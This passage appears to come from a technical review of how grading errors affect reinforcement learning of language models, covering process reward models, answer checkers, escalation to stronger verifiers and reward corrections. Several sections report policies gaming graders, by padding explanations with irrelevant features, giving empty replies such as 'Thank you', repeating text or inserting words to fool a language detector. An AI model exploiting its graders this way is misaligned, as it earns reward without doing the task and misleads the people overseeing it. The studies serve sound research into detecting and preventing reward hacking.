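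The audit also measured bias, the grader's average score minus the average true reward. Graders with positive bias are optimistic, and those with negative bias are pessimistic. The table shows both measures, along with true reward on new access rules after 150 GRPO-style updates. The policy scored 0.731 before these updates. Two figures in the last column are from two random seeds.

| Grader | Selection error | Bias | True reward after training |
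|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only, ignoring precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
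| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |

### How the policy learned to pad

After training on the sufficiency proxy, the policy's explanations scored 0.940 on that proxy, but their true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact grader raised true reward to an average of 0.871. True reward was therefore about 0.20 lower with the proxy than with the exact grader, a gap made up of 0.14 in missed improvement and 0.06 in lost ability.

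The policy had learned to cite more features. The average number rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, only three of which were relevant. The proxy gave it a perfect score, but its true reward was 0.55. The explanations became slightly shorter over training, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the padding.

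The recall-only grader also ignores irrelevant features, and it had the same effect, with the number of citations rising from 6.1 to 7.4. The grader that checked only the stated decision had the highest selection error in the table, but it barely trained the policy. Almost every explanation already stated the decision correctly, so 137 of the 150 updates had no learning signal.

The padding persisted when Arunkumar and colleagues tested the trained policies on five public sets of real access rules that were not used in training. The padding policy covered 96.5% of the relevant reasons on average, but its precision was among the lowest. It still had the highest F1 of the six models tested, 0.779, although the differences in F1 were within the margin of error. Citing reasons indiscriminately lowered precision only slightly on these rules, so the F1 score did not reveal the padding.

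### Whether optimism is what does the damage

The researchers summarised their results in one formula. Let s be the selection error and v the share of updates in which the grader's scores gave a learning signal. Damage is the average true reward after training on the exact grader, minus the true reward after training on the weakened one. It was approximately

damage = b × s × v

where b was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the same amount of ranking error in the updates, optimistic graders therefore did about 2.3 times as much damage, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 7.3. The suggested explanation is that an optimistic grader can reward a bad habit within the policy's reach, while a pessimistic one mainly wastes good examples.

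Pessimistic graders were not safe either. The grader that misread 30% of features left the policy at 0.641, about as low as the two runs with the sufficiency proxy. It did less damage per unit of ranking error, but it made more ranking errors and gave a signal on every update.

The factor of 2.3 also depends on including v. Fitting the same published results with selection error alone gives slopes of 0.60 for optimistic graders and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses the order. The reversal comes mainly from the decision-only grader, which ranked explanations badly but provided almost no signal. Without it, the optimistic slope is about 1.01, only 1.3 times the pessimistic one. A user who knows a grader's selection error but has not run a pilot to estimate v cannot assume that optimism more than doubles the damage.

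The experiment does not fully separate the effect of optimism from the effect of error type. The harmful optimistic graders rewarded padding consistently, while the harmful pessimistic graders made random mistakes. The grader that treated similar features as the same was slightly optimistic but did little harm. A direct test would compare an optimistic grader with a pessimistic one whose errors are equally consistent.

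Bias can also depend on which explanations the grader sees. The language-model grader was pessimistic on the prepared explanations but looked optimistic on the policy's own explanations before training, where it gave an average of 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731. The researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit this grader, but training with it went almost as well as with the exact grader. The language-model grader's low selection error predicted this result better than its bias did.

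A second implementation partly confirmed the results. It used different software and hardware and included a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency proxy did damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The original formula also predicted too much damage in the first new set of runs, 0.311 when the actual figure was 0.084.

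Optimistic graders again had the steeper slope, this time by a factor of 3.2 (95% interval 1.0 to 10.5), so the direction replicated but the size remains uncertain. With matching model settings, heavy misreading caused damage of about 0.07 in two runs and the sufficiency proxy caused about 0.08 and 0.09, so the absolute difference was again small.

The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller damage, including the number of trainable weights and the numerical precision, but none accounted for it. The policy's initial ability did matter for Phi-3.5-mini, which showed almost no damage when it started weak but clear damage after more preparatory training, perhaps because it had to write competent explanations before it could pad them effectively.

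### Training on the scores of a PRM

Policies have learned to exploit similar weaknesses in PRMs, which do grade individual steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K, used its step scores as rewards, and compared two ways of turning those scores into a learning signal.

The standard method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Suppose a solution has three planning steps that score 0.8 each, followed by two flawed calculations that score −0.5 and −0.4. Ignoring the baseline, the five steps receive 1.5, 0.7, −0.1, −0.9 and −0.4. Training then encourages the first two planning steps and discourages the calculations. A solution that stops after the planning would earn a total of 2.4 instead of 1.5.

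In the experiment, the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Training with summed rewards collapsed after about 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before this training. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so every step up to and including the worst one receives the lowest score, and later steps receive 0. In the example, the first four steps would get −0.5 and the last 0, so training would no longer encourage the planning steps in a failed solution. With this change, the best saved version of the policy reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from training on answer checks alone.

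The minimum only postponed the problem. At about update 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's scores kept rising. The policy had begun to give empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Thank you." These responses contain no mathematics and therefore no mathematical errors, and the PRM judges each step without knowing whether anything follows it. In the worked example, stopping after the planning steps also raises the minimum from −0.5 to 0.8, so this rule still rewards avoiding the difficult part.

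Combining the minimum with answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the best average to 53.3%. But when the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in this combined method, training collapsed at update 365. Long, repetitive responses had begun to pass the answer check, and the policy adopted this pattern in about five updates, so testing the grader a few updates earlier would have given little warning.

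In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 competition problems, using GRPO with only a PRM's scores as rewards. With a small Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%.

To find out what the PRM was rewarding, they reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. About 43% of the gain therefore depended on the wording. The rest remained after rewording, but it is not evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems had hardly improved.

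When the reward was the minimum step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the policy reached a perfect score and zero accuracy within 100 updates. It answered every problem with the same sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. This matches the empty responses in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments by Tiwari and colleagues used problems much too hard for the policy, so false acceptances supplied nearly all the reward from the start. Easier problems would have given the PRM more correct solutions to reward.

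### How much a better PRM helped

In their work on VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH problems twice, once with a final-answer checker and once with the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They then tested both policies on easier problems. The first policy solved 71.1% of the GSM8K problems and the second solved 31.2%. On MATH-500, the two policies solved 39.8% and 14.2%, respectively. The paper does not give the model's scores before this training, so it is unclear how much ability the second policy lost.

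The training PRM gave the second policy's solutions an average score of 0.51, while Math-Shepherd, a PRM not used in that training, gave them an average of 0.03. Wrong solutions with high PRM scores also tended to be longer and have more steps than wrong solutions with low scores.

A PRM's benchmark results did not predict how well it worked as a reward. Math-Shepherd did far worse than the Qwen PRM on ProcessBench. But when Agrawal and colleagues used Math-Shepherd's scores as the reward, the policy solved 36.2% of MATH-500, more than twice the share it solved with the Qwen PRM. The comparison appears to rest on one run per PRM, so chance could explain part of the gap. It still suggests that how easily a policy can exploit a grader may matter more than how many errors the grader makes on a fixed set of solutions.

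PRISM, the retrained version of the Qwen PRM with a lower α, is a more direct test of whether fewer false acceptances help. When Agrawal and colleagues used PRISM's scores as the reward, the policy solved 42.5% of GSM8K, compared with 31.2% when they used the original PRM's scores.

PRISM almost certainly started from the same model as the VeriGate experiments. The PRISM paper calls it only "Qwen2.5-1.5B", but the two papers share authors and report identical results for the original PRM on all six benchmarks. If so, PRISM's policy was still about 29 points behind the one trained on answer checks. Reducing false acceptances closed a little over a quarter of the gap on GSM8K and less than a tenth on MATH-500. On two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, PRISM's policy did slightly worse than the one trained with the original PRM.

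PRM scores did not always make training worse. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, GSM8K accuracy was 92.0% with PRM scores and 92.3% with answer checks. But the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in this model, which may have limited how much it could change. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy also reached 71.0% when training used PRM scores only for groups in which every answer was wrong.

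PRM scores worked even better than answer checks for training on problems that the small policy never solved before training. After training on 2,969 such MATH problems with PRM scores, the policy solved 64.5% of GSM8K, compared with 49.4% after training with answer checks, which provided almost no signal. During the PRM training, the scores rose while accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so the policy seems to have learned something useful while also exploiting the grader.

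### Leaky code tests that did little harm

Some consistent false acceptances have much smaller effects. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors in MBPP, an existing set of tests for short Python programs. Each task has about three tests, so some wrong programs pass, and the same wrong program passes every time. The grader judged whole programs, not steps.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks, using either the original tests or a much larger set that averaged about 105 tests per task. Each condition had five runs of 400 updates, with the same tasks and random seeds. Under the original tests, solutions that failed the larger test set added 8.4 percentage points to the measured training reward. But on new tasks, policies trained with the larger test set were only 0.20 points better. The 95% upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, well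 below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

Only some of the 8.4 points came from wrong programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded solutions that failed the larger test set and confirmed real errors in about 48% of them. In some of the others, the tests were at fault. The confirmed false acceptances had no detectable effect on average accuracy.

The policy also showed no sign of learning to trigger them. The share of rewarded solutions that were false acceptances was already at its usual level in the first few updates and did not grow, even in a follow-up that trained for twice as long. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training and could predict from them fairly well which tasks would produce the most false acceptances (rank correlation 0.80).

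Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, also stayed within the 1.5-point margin. In an exploratory analysis, the first model improved less on new tasks with weak tests after training on the original tests, but the other two did not clearly show the same effect. The study covers only short programs and models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or longer training could still learn to exploit such tests.

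Weak tests probably had a different effect from the planted triggers because each test accepts particular wrong programs for one task. A program that wrongly passes a test for sorting a list would not help on a task about dates, so the policy has no single habit to learn. But the word "python" worked on every problem, and padding worked on every explanation. A PRM is probably closer to those cases, because the same network grades every problem, and a style that raises its scores on one problem may raise them on many others.

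## What false rejections do to a trained policy

A false rejection gives a correct solution the same reward as a wrong one. The policy earns no reward by causing these errors, so if they follow a pattern, training usually makes them rarer. But they can leave the few correct solutions to a hard problem unrewarded, make the policy stop using sound methods that the grader doesn't recognise, or change how the policy writes. Most of the evidence again comes from graders that judge final answers.

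### Lost signal on hard problems

Many answer checkers use fixed rules to compare the policy's answer with a reference, and they often reject correct answers that are written differently. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, audited a widely used rule-based checker, Prime Verifier. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, then collected about 226,000 correctly formatted answers that the checker had rejected. Two language models compared these answers with the references and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers read 200 of the answers judged correct and disagreed with the models on one.

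Differences in wording were the most common cause of false rejections, followed by formatting and notation. One problem asks whether a stopped clock or a clock that is one minute slow shows the correct time more often. The checker rejected the answer "stopped" because the reference answer was a full sentence.

The 38.5% figure is a share of rejections, so it differs from the false-rejection rate β, which is a share of correct answers. If most of the answers the checker accepted were correct, β was probably a little over 10%.

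Even a moderate β can remove much of the training signal, because a policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is rejected. Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 5,000 difficult problems with eight answers per group, and had language models recheck the answers. On average, about 20% of the answers were false rejections. In one comparison, the checker rejected all eight answers for 50% of the problems, while the recheck did so for 35%. The policy therefore learned nothing from 15% of the problems even though it had solved each of them at least once. This loss shrank as training went on.

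Difficult training sets provide little reward signal, so losing any of it to false rejections matters more. In their work on VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned no reward on 79.2% of the problems in DAPO-MATH, one such set. After one pass through the data, the figure was still 77.5%.

An average β can hide this damage if the errors fall mainly on hard problems. As noted earlier, language models judging whole solutions rejected 49.0% of correct ones in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Suppose half of a policy's problems are hard, with 5% of solutions correct, and half are easy, with 90% correct. At those rejection rates, β is only about 3% overall, because nearly all correct solutions come from easy problems. But if the grader makes no false acceptances, the share of hard problems on which a group of eight solutions earns any reward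 falls from 34% to 19%. Zhou and colleagues also found that the acceptance rate for correct solutions varied more among hard problems, so some may lose far more reward than others.

Some checkers reject every attempt at a task, right or wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents, found that such programs caused 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. They made up about a third of the 222 programs in one batch. A β of 0.3 spread evenly over all tasks slows the policy's learning on each, but if it comes from programs like these, the policy learns normally on most tasks and nothing on the rest, however long training lasts.

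### Rechecking rejected answers

To recover lost rewards, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, also called TinyV, to recheck every answer that the rules reject. If the rules have error rates α₁ and β₁, and the rechecker has rates α₂ and β₂ on the answers it sees, the combined rates are

β = β₁β₂ and α = α₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂

Rechecking can therefore only lower β and raise α. Suppose the rules reject 20% of correct answers and never accept a wrong one, and the rechecker has an α₂ of 0.05 and a β₂ of 0.1. Then β falls to 0.02, α rises to 0.05, and Youden's index J improves from 0.80 to 0.93. But if the policy is right only 10% of the time, almost a third of its rewards go to wrong answers.

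The table shows the accuracy of policies trained with the rules alone and with rechecking, in percent.

| Policy and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with rechecking | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
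| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with rechecking | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

Rechecking raised the averages by 2.6 and 2.8 points and added only 6% to training time. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because the rules had rejected a correct answer to each. They also chose training problems on which the rules had made false rejections, so the gain on ordinary data would probably be smaller.

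Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false-acceptance rate is unreported. Without it, nobody can tell how many wrong answers the rechecker rewarded, or whether a policy could learn to trigger those errors during longer training.

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem that false rejections slow learning. But their proof takes as a lemma that the policy trained on accurate rewards is ahead at every update, so the experiments are better evidence.

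Avoiding hard-to-check problems did not work better than tolerating the grading errors. Policies trained on 5,000 problems with simple answers scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, lower than policies trained on the hard-to-check problems and graded by rules alone.

### Rejected methods and styles

A grader that consistently rejects one sound method can narrow the range of methods a policy uses. Suppose 30% of a policy's solutions to a type of problem use algebra, 10% use a valid geometric argument, and 60% are wrong. If the grader accepts the algebra and rejects the geometry, the geometric solutions get no more reward than the wrong ones. Training can still bring accuracy close to 100% as algebra takes over, but the policy may lose the geometric method, which it might need for problems that algebra doesn't solve. A perfect grader can also narrow the range, since Rad and colleagues'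 model predicts that the most common correct approach crowds out the others. False rejections add to this effect and can eliminate even the most common method.

Changes in style are easier to observe. In the arithmetic experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, one checker rejected correct answers if the solution contained the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. Policies trained with a perfect checker often use this code. The policies trained with the faulty checker stopped using it and then learned almost normally. Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.2% and OLMo3-7B reached 93.0%, compared with 85.6% and 93.5% with a perfect checker.

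Another checker rejected every correct answer that a language-detection program classified as English, so β was close to 1 at the start. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to insert repetitive English words that made the program misidentify the language. In both cases β fell quickly and accuracy then rose, though after a longer delay than with the formatting rule. A user who looked only at accuracy would not notice that the policy had stopped answering in readable English.

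When a checker's errors follow a consistent pattern, the policy can more easily avoid false rejections and exploit false acceptances. It can't avoid random false rejections by changing how it answers. When the checker rejected a random half of all correct answers, OLMo3 reached 80.0%, well below its result with the formatting rule.

### When final accuracy falls

The researchers say that false rejections delay learning. If training ends before the policy catches up, its final accuracy is lower. OLMo3 fell behind in the run with random rejections, and also when the checker rejected correct answers that lacked the LaTeX code, where it reached 84.6%. The reason is unclear, since solutions often contain that code anyway. Even with 16 attempts per problem, OLMo3 solved 87.0% after random rejections and 90.0% after the formatting rule, compared with 96.2% after training without errors. Qwen3's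 single-attempt accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points under the same two conditions.

These runs lasted 500 updates, with the learning rate decreasing towards the end, so they can't show whether OLMo3 would eventually have caught up. In Rad and colleagues' model with a KL penalty, the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so longer training may not make up for false rejections. If a checker rejects every correct answer in some subject, the policy has nothing to learn from in that subject. The same is true if the policy never produces the form of answer that the checker accepts. Qwen3 could escape the English rule only because it sometimes wrote correct answers in another language.

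### Step graders and self-correction

Step graders can also penalise useful habits, such as trying an approach that may not work or going back to fix a mistake. A grader that marks every step without clear progress as flawed will reject true steps that help the policy rule something out, which discourages exploration.

Some PRMs learn from their training labels to penalise corrections. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), for example, a program found the first mistake in each solution and labelled that step and all later ones as wrong. This makes sense if every later step depends on the mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes the same assumption, but only for solutions that never backtrack. For solutions that do backtrack, it proposes removing any retracted reasoning and grading only the rest.

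*Beyond the First Error* (2025) measured how PRMs handle self-correction by comparing their accuracy on solutions with no flawed steps and on solutions with a mistake that was later corrected. All the solutions had correct final answers. The table shows each PRM's accuracy.

| PRM | No flawed steps | Mistake corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
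| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Errors by the PRMs may explain only part of the drop. A perfect step grader would also flag the original mistake, so a system that requires every step to pass would reject all of these solutions. Accepting them would require combining the step grades differently.

The pen problem shows how this could affect training. Suppose the policy writes three solutions. The first is correct throughout, and its lowest step score is 0.9. The second calculates 18 − 2 = 14 and reaches the wrong answer, but the PRM misses the error, and the lowest step score is 0.6. The third makes the same error but corrects it and reaches the right answer. The PRM detects the mistake when it reaches the correction, and because it has learned to give low scores to everything after a mistake, it scores the correction 0.2. If the reward is the lowest step score, GRPO gives the three solutions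 advantages of about 1.16, 0.12 and −1.28. Training then slightly encourages the uncorrected mistake and strongly discourages the correction.

Long solutions can also exceed a PRM's input limit. According to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), most open PRMs accept only short texts, such as 4,000 tokens, while long reasoning can run to 32,000. A late correction may fall outside that limit.

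Correct solutions to hard problems can also get low scores even when they contain no self-correction. Agrawal and colleagues multiplied a PRM's step scores and compared the products with whether the final answers were correct. The two matched fairly well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions scored low on OlympiadBench and especially on DAPO-MATH. Not all of these low scores are false rejections. Some solutions may reach the right answer through flawed steps, and multiplying scores penalises long solutions.

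### Sound steps in failed solutions

Training on final answers also penalises sound steps. When a solution fails, GRPO makes every step in it less likely, as if a step grader had rejected them all. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a PRM to look for the first error in 3,000 failed solutions. In 88% of them, at least one sound step came before the error, and on average these early steps made up 34% of the solution.

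To test whether the early steps were useful, the researchers took 30 problems from the AIME 2025 competition and had a model continue its failed solutions from just before the first error. The continuations solved eight problems that the model had failed in all 32 ordinary attempts. But each problem had up to 32 failed solutions, each continued 32 times, so the extra attempts may explain part of the improvement.

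Liu and colleagues then trained policies with an added reward for most of the steps before the first error in a failed solution. Across three Qwen3 models, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 128 attempts was 2.5 to 6.6 points higher. This is the closest evidence that penalising sound steps narrows a policy, because a policy that keeps more approaches should solve more problems over many attempts. However, the method also gives a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, and it changes how GRPO normalises rewards, so the gains may have other causes.

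The researchers argue that flagging an error too early does no harm, because the added reward still goes only to sound steps. They therefore chose a strict threshold of 0.8. At that threshold, the PRM flagged a step before the first error in 25.0% of 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong final answers, and a step after it in 7.3%. With a threshold of 0.5, the figures were 11.2% and 14.6%.

Their argument depends on using the PRM only for failed solutions. If the average reward in a group is 0.3, a sound step that comes after a premature flag gets an advantage of −0.3, but ordinary GRPO would have penalised it as well. A PRM that also grades successful solutions can penalise steps that led to the right answer, which ordinary GRPO would not do.

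No experiment appears to isolate false rejections of steps during training. Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes covers 16 studies, none of which planted such errors. Experiments that train on PRM scores combine false rejections with false acceptances. The decimal sums in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* would suit a cleaner test, because a program could check every line. Researchers could reject randomly chosen sound lines in one run and only lines that correct earlier mistakes in another, then measure accuracy and how often the policy still corrects itself.

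### Are false rejections the harmless error?

The claim holds best when the grader rejects a style that the policy can easily change and the policy has other correct solutions to learn from. False rejections alone never caused a collapse in the planted experiments, whereas rewarding the word "python" left OLMo3 with 2.0% accuracy.

That contrast depends on whether the policy can exploit the false acceptances. When the errors were random, neither type was consistently safer. OLMo3 ended at 87.4% when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers and at 80.0% when it rejected half of all correct ones. Qwen3 ended at 82.2% with the false acceptances and 84.1% with the false rejections.

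Some apparent false rejections are mistakes in the labels. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined cases in which language models rejected whole proofs that annotators had marked correct. The strongest models often found serious errors that the annotators missed, while many smaller models raised unfounded objections. A strict grader may therefore do less harm than expected from its measured β, but only if it is good enough to find real errors.

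False rejections can also change the effect of false acceptances. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* combined the checker that rejected English with the one that accepted any solution containing "Certainly", and rejection took priority when both rules applied. Qwen3 switched to Chinese and stopped using the trigger word, and its learning was only delayed. OLMo3's accuracy levelled off when the checker's only error was accepting "Certainly", but collapsed when the checker made both errors.

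## Methods that treat the two errors differently

Moving a grader's threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. Retraining the grader, as PRISM does, is meant to improve that trade-off. A third approach keeps the same grader but changes how the system uses its verdicts. The system can send doubtful items to a better check, adjust rewards for known error rates, or learn only from the kind of verdict that is more often right.

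### Sending doubtful items to a stronger check

In papers on character recognition from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow gave classifiers the option of declining to decide. If every error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of d, the best rule is to accept the most probable label only if its probability is at least 1 − d.

For a step grader, declining can mean asking a person or a stronger model. Let C_E be the cost of that check, and suppose that it is always right. If p is the probability that the step is flawed, the expected costs are

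- pass: p × C_FA
- flag: (1 − p) × C_FR
- escalate: C_E

The system should pass the step if p is below C_E / C_FA, flag it if p is above 1 − C_E / C_FR, and escalate it in between. This middle range exists only if C_E is less than C_FA × C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR). If C_FA and C_FR are both 1, for example, escalating is never worthwhile when C_E is above 0.5.

In the 10,000-step example, suppose we assign a loss of 9 to a false acceptance, 1 to a false rejection and 0.5 to a check. The two thresholds on p are then 5.6% and 50%.

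| Probability of being flawed | Steps | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8,000 | Pass | 1,440 (160 false acceptances) |
| 24% | 1,000 | Escalate | 500 (1,000 checks) |
| 60% | 1,000 | Flag | 400 (400 false rejections) |

The total is 2,340, compared with 2,600 for the best single threshold. All of the improvement comes from fewer false rejections, with β falling from 0.129 to 0.044. α stays at 0.16 because the remaining false acceptances are in the group that passes unchecked. If each check added only 0.3 to the total, the 60% group would also be worth escalating, and the total would fall to 2,040.

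These gains depend on the accuracy of the stronger check. If it passed more than 12% of the flawed steps in the 24% group, escalating that group would be worse than flagging it. TinyV applies the same idea only to rejected answers, so it also depends on the accuracy of its second check.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, apply the three-way choice to language models. They call the cheap grader the weak verifier and the expensive one the strong verifier. Their objective adds up the share of items sent to the strong verifier, α times a weight λ₁, and β times a weight λ₂. If the weak verifier's score w is the true probability that an item is correct, the lowest expected cost for that item is

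min{1, a(1 − w), bw}

where a = λ₁/f, b = λ₂/(1 − f), and f is the share of items that are wrong. The three terms are the costs of escalating, accepting and rejecting. This is Chow's rule with the cost of a check set to 1, so the system accepts above 1 − 1/a and rejects below 1/b. The example above corresponds to a = 18 and b = 2, which means accepting scores above 0.944 and rejecting scores below 0.5.

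The formula also shows that calibration alone is not enough for escalation to save money. Many of the weak verifier's scores must also be close to 0 or 1. A weak verifier that gives every item the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but the system would treat all items alike.

### Controlling both errors as items arrive

Because real scores are often miscalibrated, Kiyani and colleagues also developed Selective Strong Verification, an algorithm that needs no calibration. The user sets a target for each error rate, and the algorithm adjusts both thresholds as items arrive. It escalates every item between the thresholds, plus a small random sample of the rest, because errors in its confident verdicts would otherwise go undetected.

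Suppose the target for α is 15%. Each time the strong verifier finds a wrong item, the acceptance threshold rises by 0.85 units if the item scored above it and falls by 0.15 units if the item scored below it. These movements balance when 15% of wrong items score above the threshold. An item that had a one in ten chance of being checked counts ten times, to make up for similar items that went unchecked. The rejection threshold moves the same way, using correct items.

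The researchers tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles. The algorithm judged each digit when the model proposed it, so the error rates are for individual steps.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong verifier for every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

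With both targets at 1%, the algorithm used 46% fewer strong checks and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. It saved less when grading whole answers to the hardest MATH problems tested, where the weak scores were less decisive. On those problems, it reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when it used the strong verifier every time.

With both targets set at 5%, the observed error rates were between 4.3% and 5.4% in all the tests. The formal guarantee is much looser because it adds a margin that shrinks slowly as the number of items grows. If each confident verdict has a 10% chance of being checked and the step size is 0.05, the margin on α at 95% confidence is about 35 percentage points with 1,000 wrong items and about 3 points with 100,000.

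The guarantee allows later items to depend on earlier verdicts in any way, so in principle it covers a policy that learns from the grades. If the policy learned to write flawed steps that score highly, the random checks would find some of them, the acceptance threshold would rise, and the method would escalate more often. But policies can adopt an exploit within a few updates, and the guarantee covers only the average error rate over the whole run. It also doesn't cover each type of problem separately, so α could be 5% overall and far higher on hard problems. The method counts errors only against the strong verifier, so it can't detect that verifier's own mistakes.

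### Correcting rewards for known error rates

Strong checks on every doubtful item may take too many resources during training. A less demanding option is to estimate the grader's error rates and adjust its rewards accordingly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived two such corrections for graders of final answers.

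The backward correction aims to recover the reward that a perfect grader would give. If r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, and errors are random, a correct solution has an average reward of 1 − β and a wrong one has an average reward of α. The corrected reward is

(r − α) / (1 − α − β)

The corrected reward averages 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. With a false acceptance rate α of 0.1 and a false rejection rate β of 0.2, a pass receives a reward of 1.29 and a rejection −0.14. Computing it requires α to set the zero point and both rates to set the scale. The denominator, 1 − α − β, is Youden's index J, so the corrected rewards become very noisy as J approaches zero. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, for example, a pass receives 6 and a rejection −4.

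This formula predates work on language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) derived a general version for any number of reward levels by inverting the matrix of error probabilities. *CleanRM* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to the loss used to train a reward model and allows error rates to differ between items.

The forward correction gives each passed solution a weight of β and each rejected one a weight of β − 1. The average weights are then

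correct solution: (1 − β) × β + β × (β − 1) = 0

wrong solution: α × β + (1 − α) × (β − 1) = −J

On average, training leaves correct solutions alone and makes wrong ones less likely. α affects only the size of that decrease, so the user needs to know only β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, a pass gets a weight of 0.2 and a rejection gets −0.8. If β is zero, a pass gets no weight and the policy learns only from rejections.

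Gupta and Joshi explain that both corrections have to be applied after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and normalising undoes the shift and the rescaling. The two forward weights differ by exactly 1, as the original rewards do, so subtracting the group's mean removes the change.

In basic policy-gradient training, adding a constant to every reward does not change the average update. Uncorrected rewards and forward weights therefore both give J times the clean update when errors are random. Any gain from the forward correction must come from something else, such as less variable updates or an interaction with clipping and normalisation. The backward correction, by contrast, restores the full size of the update, which matters most when the reward is balanced against a KL penalty.

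To estimate β, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers, and the model rechecks 70 of the 700 rejected answers and finds 7 correct. The checker then rejected about 70 correct answers in total. If all 300 accepted answers are correct, β is about 70/370, or 19%. The estimate still depends partly on α, which this calculation assumes is close to zero.

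When Gupta and Joshi planted false rejections that depended on the answer's format, the model scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the two corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated both error rates of real reward models from labelled data, and their correction gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics and up to 1.5 on code. With planted random errors, their corrected Llama-3.2-1B outperformed the same model trained without errors, which suggests that the correction does more than remove noise.

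### When wrong labels follow the model's own mistakes

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tests the forward correction on errors that are not random. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose reference answers were the model's own wrong answers. Before training, they removed 16.4% of an existing set of such labels because those answers were actually right.

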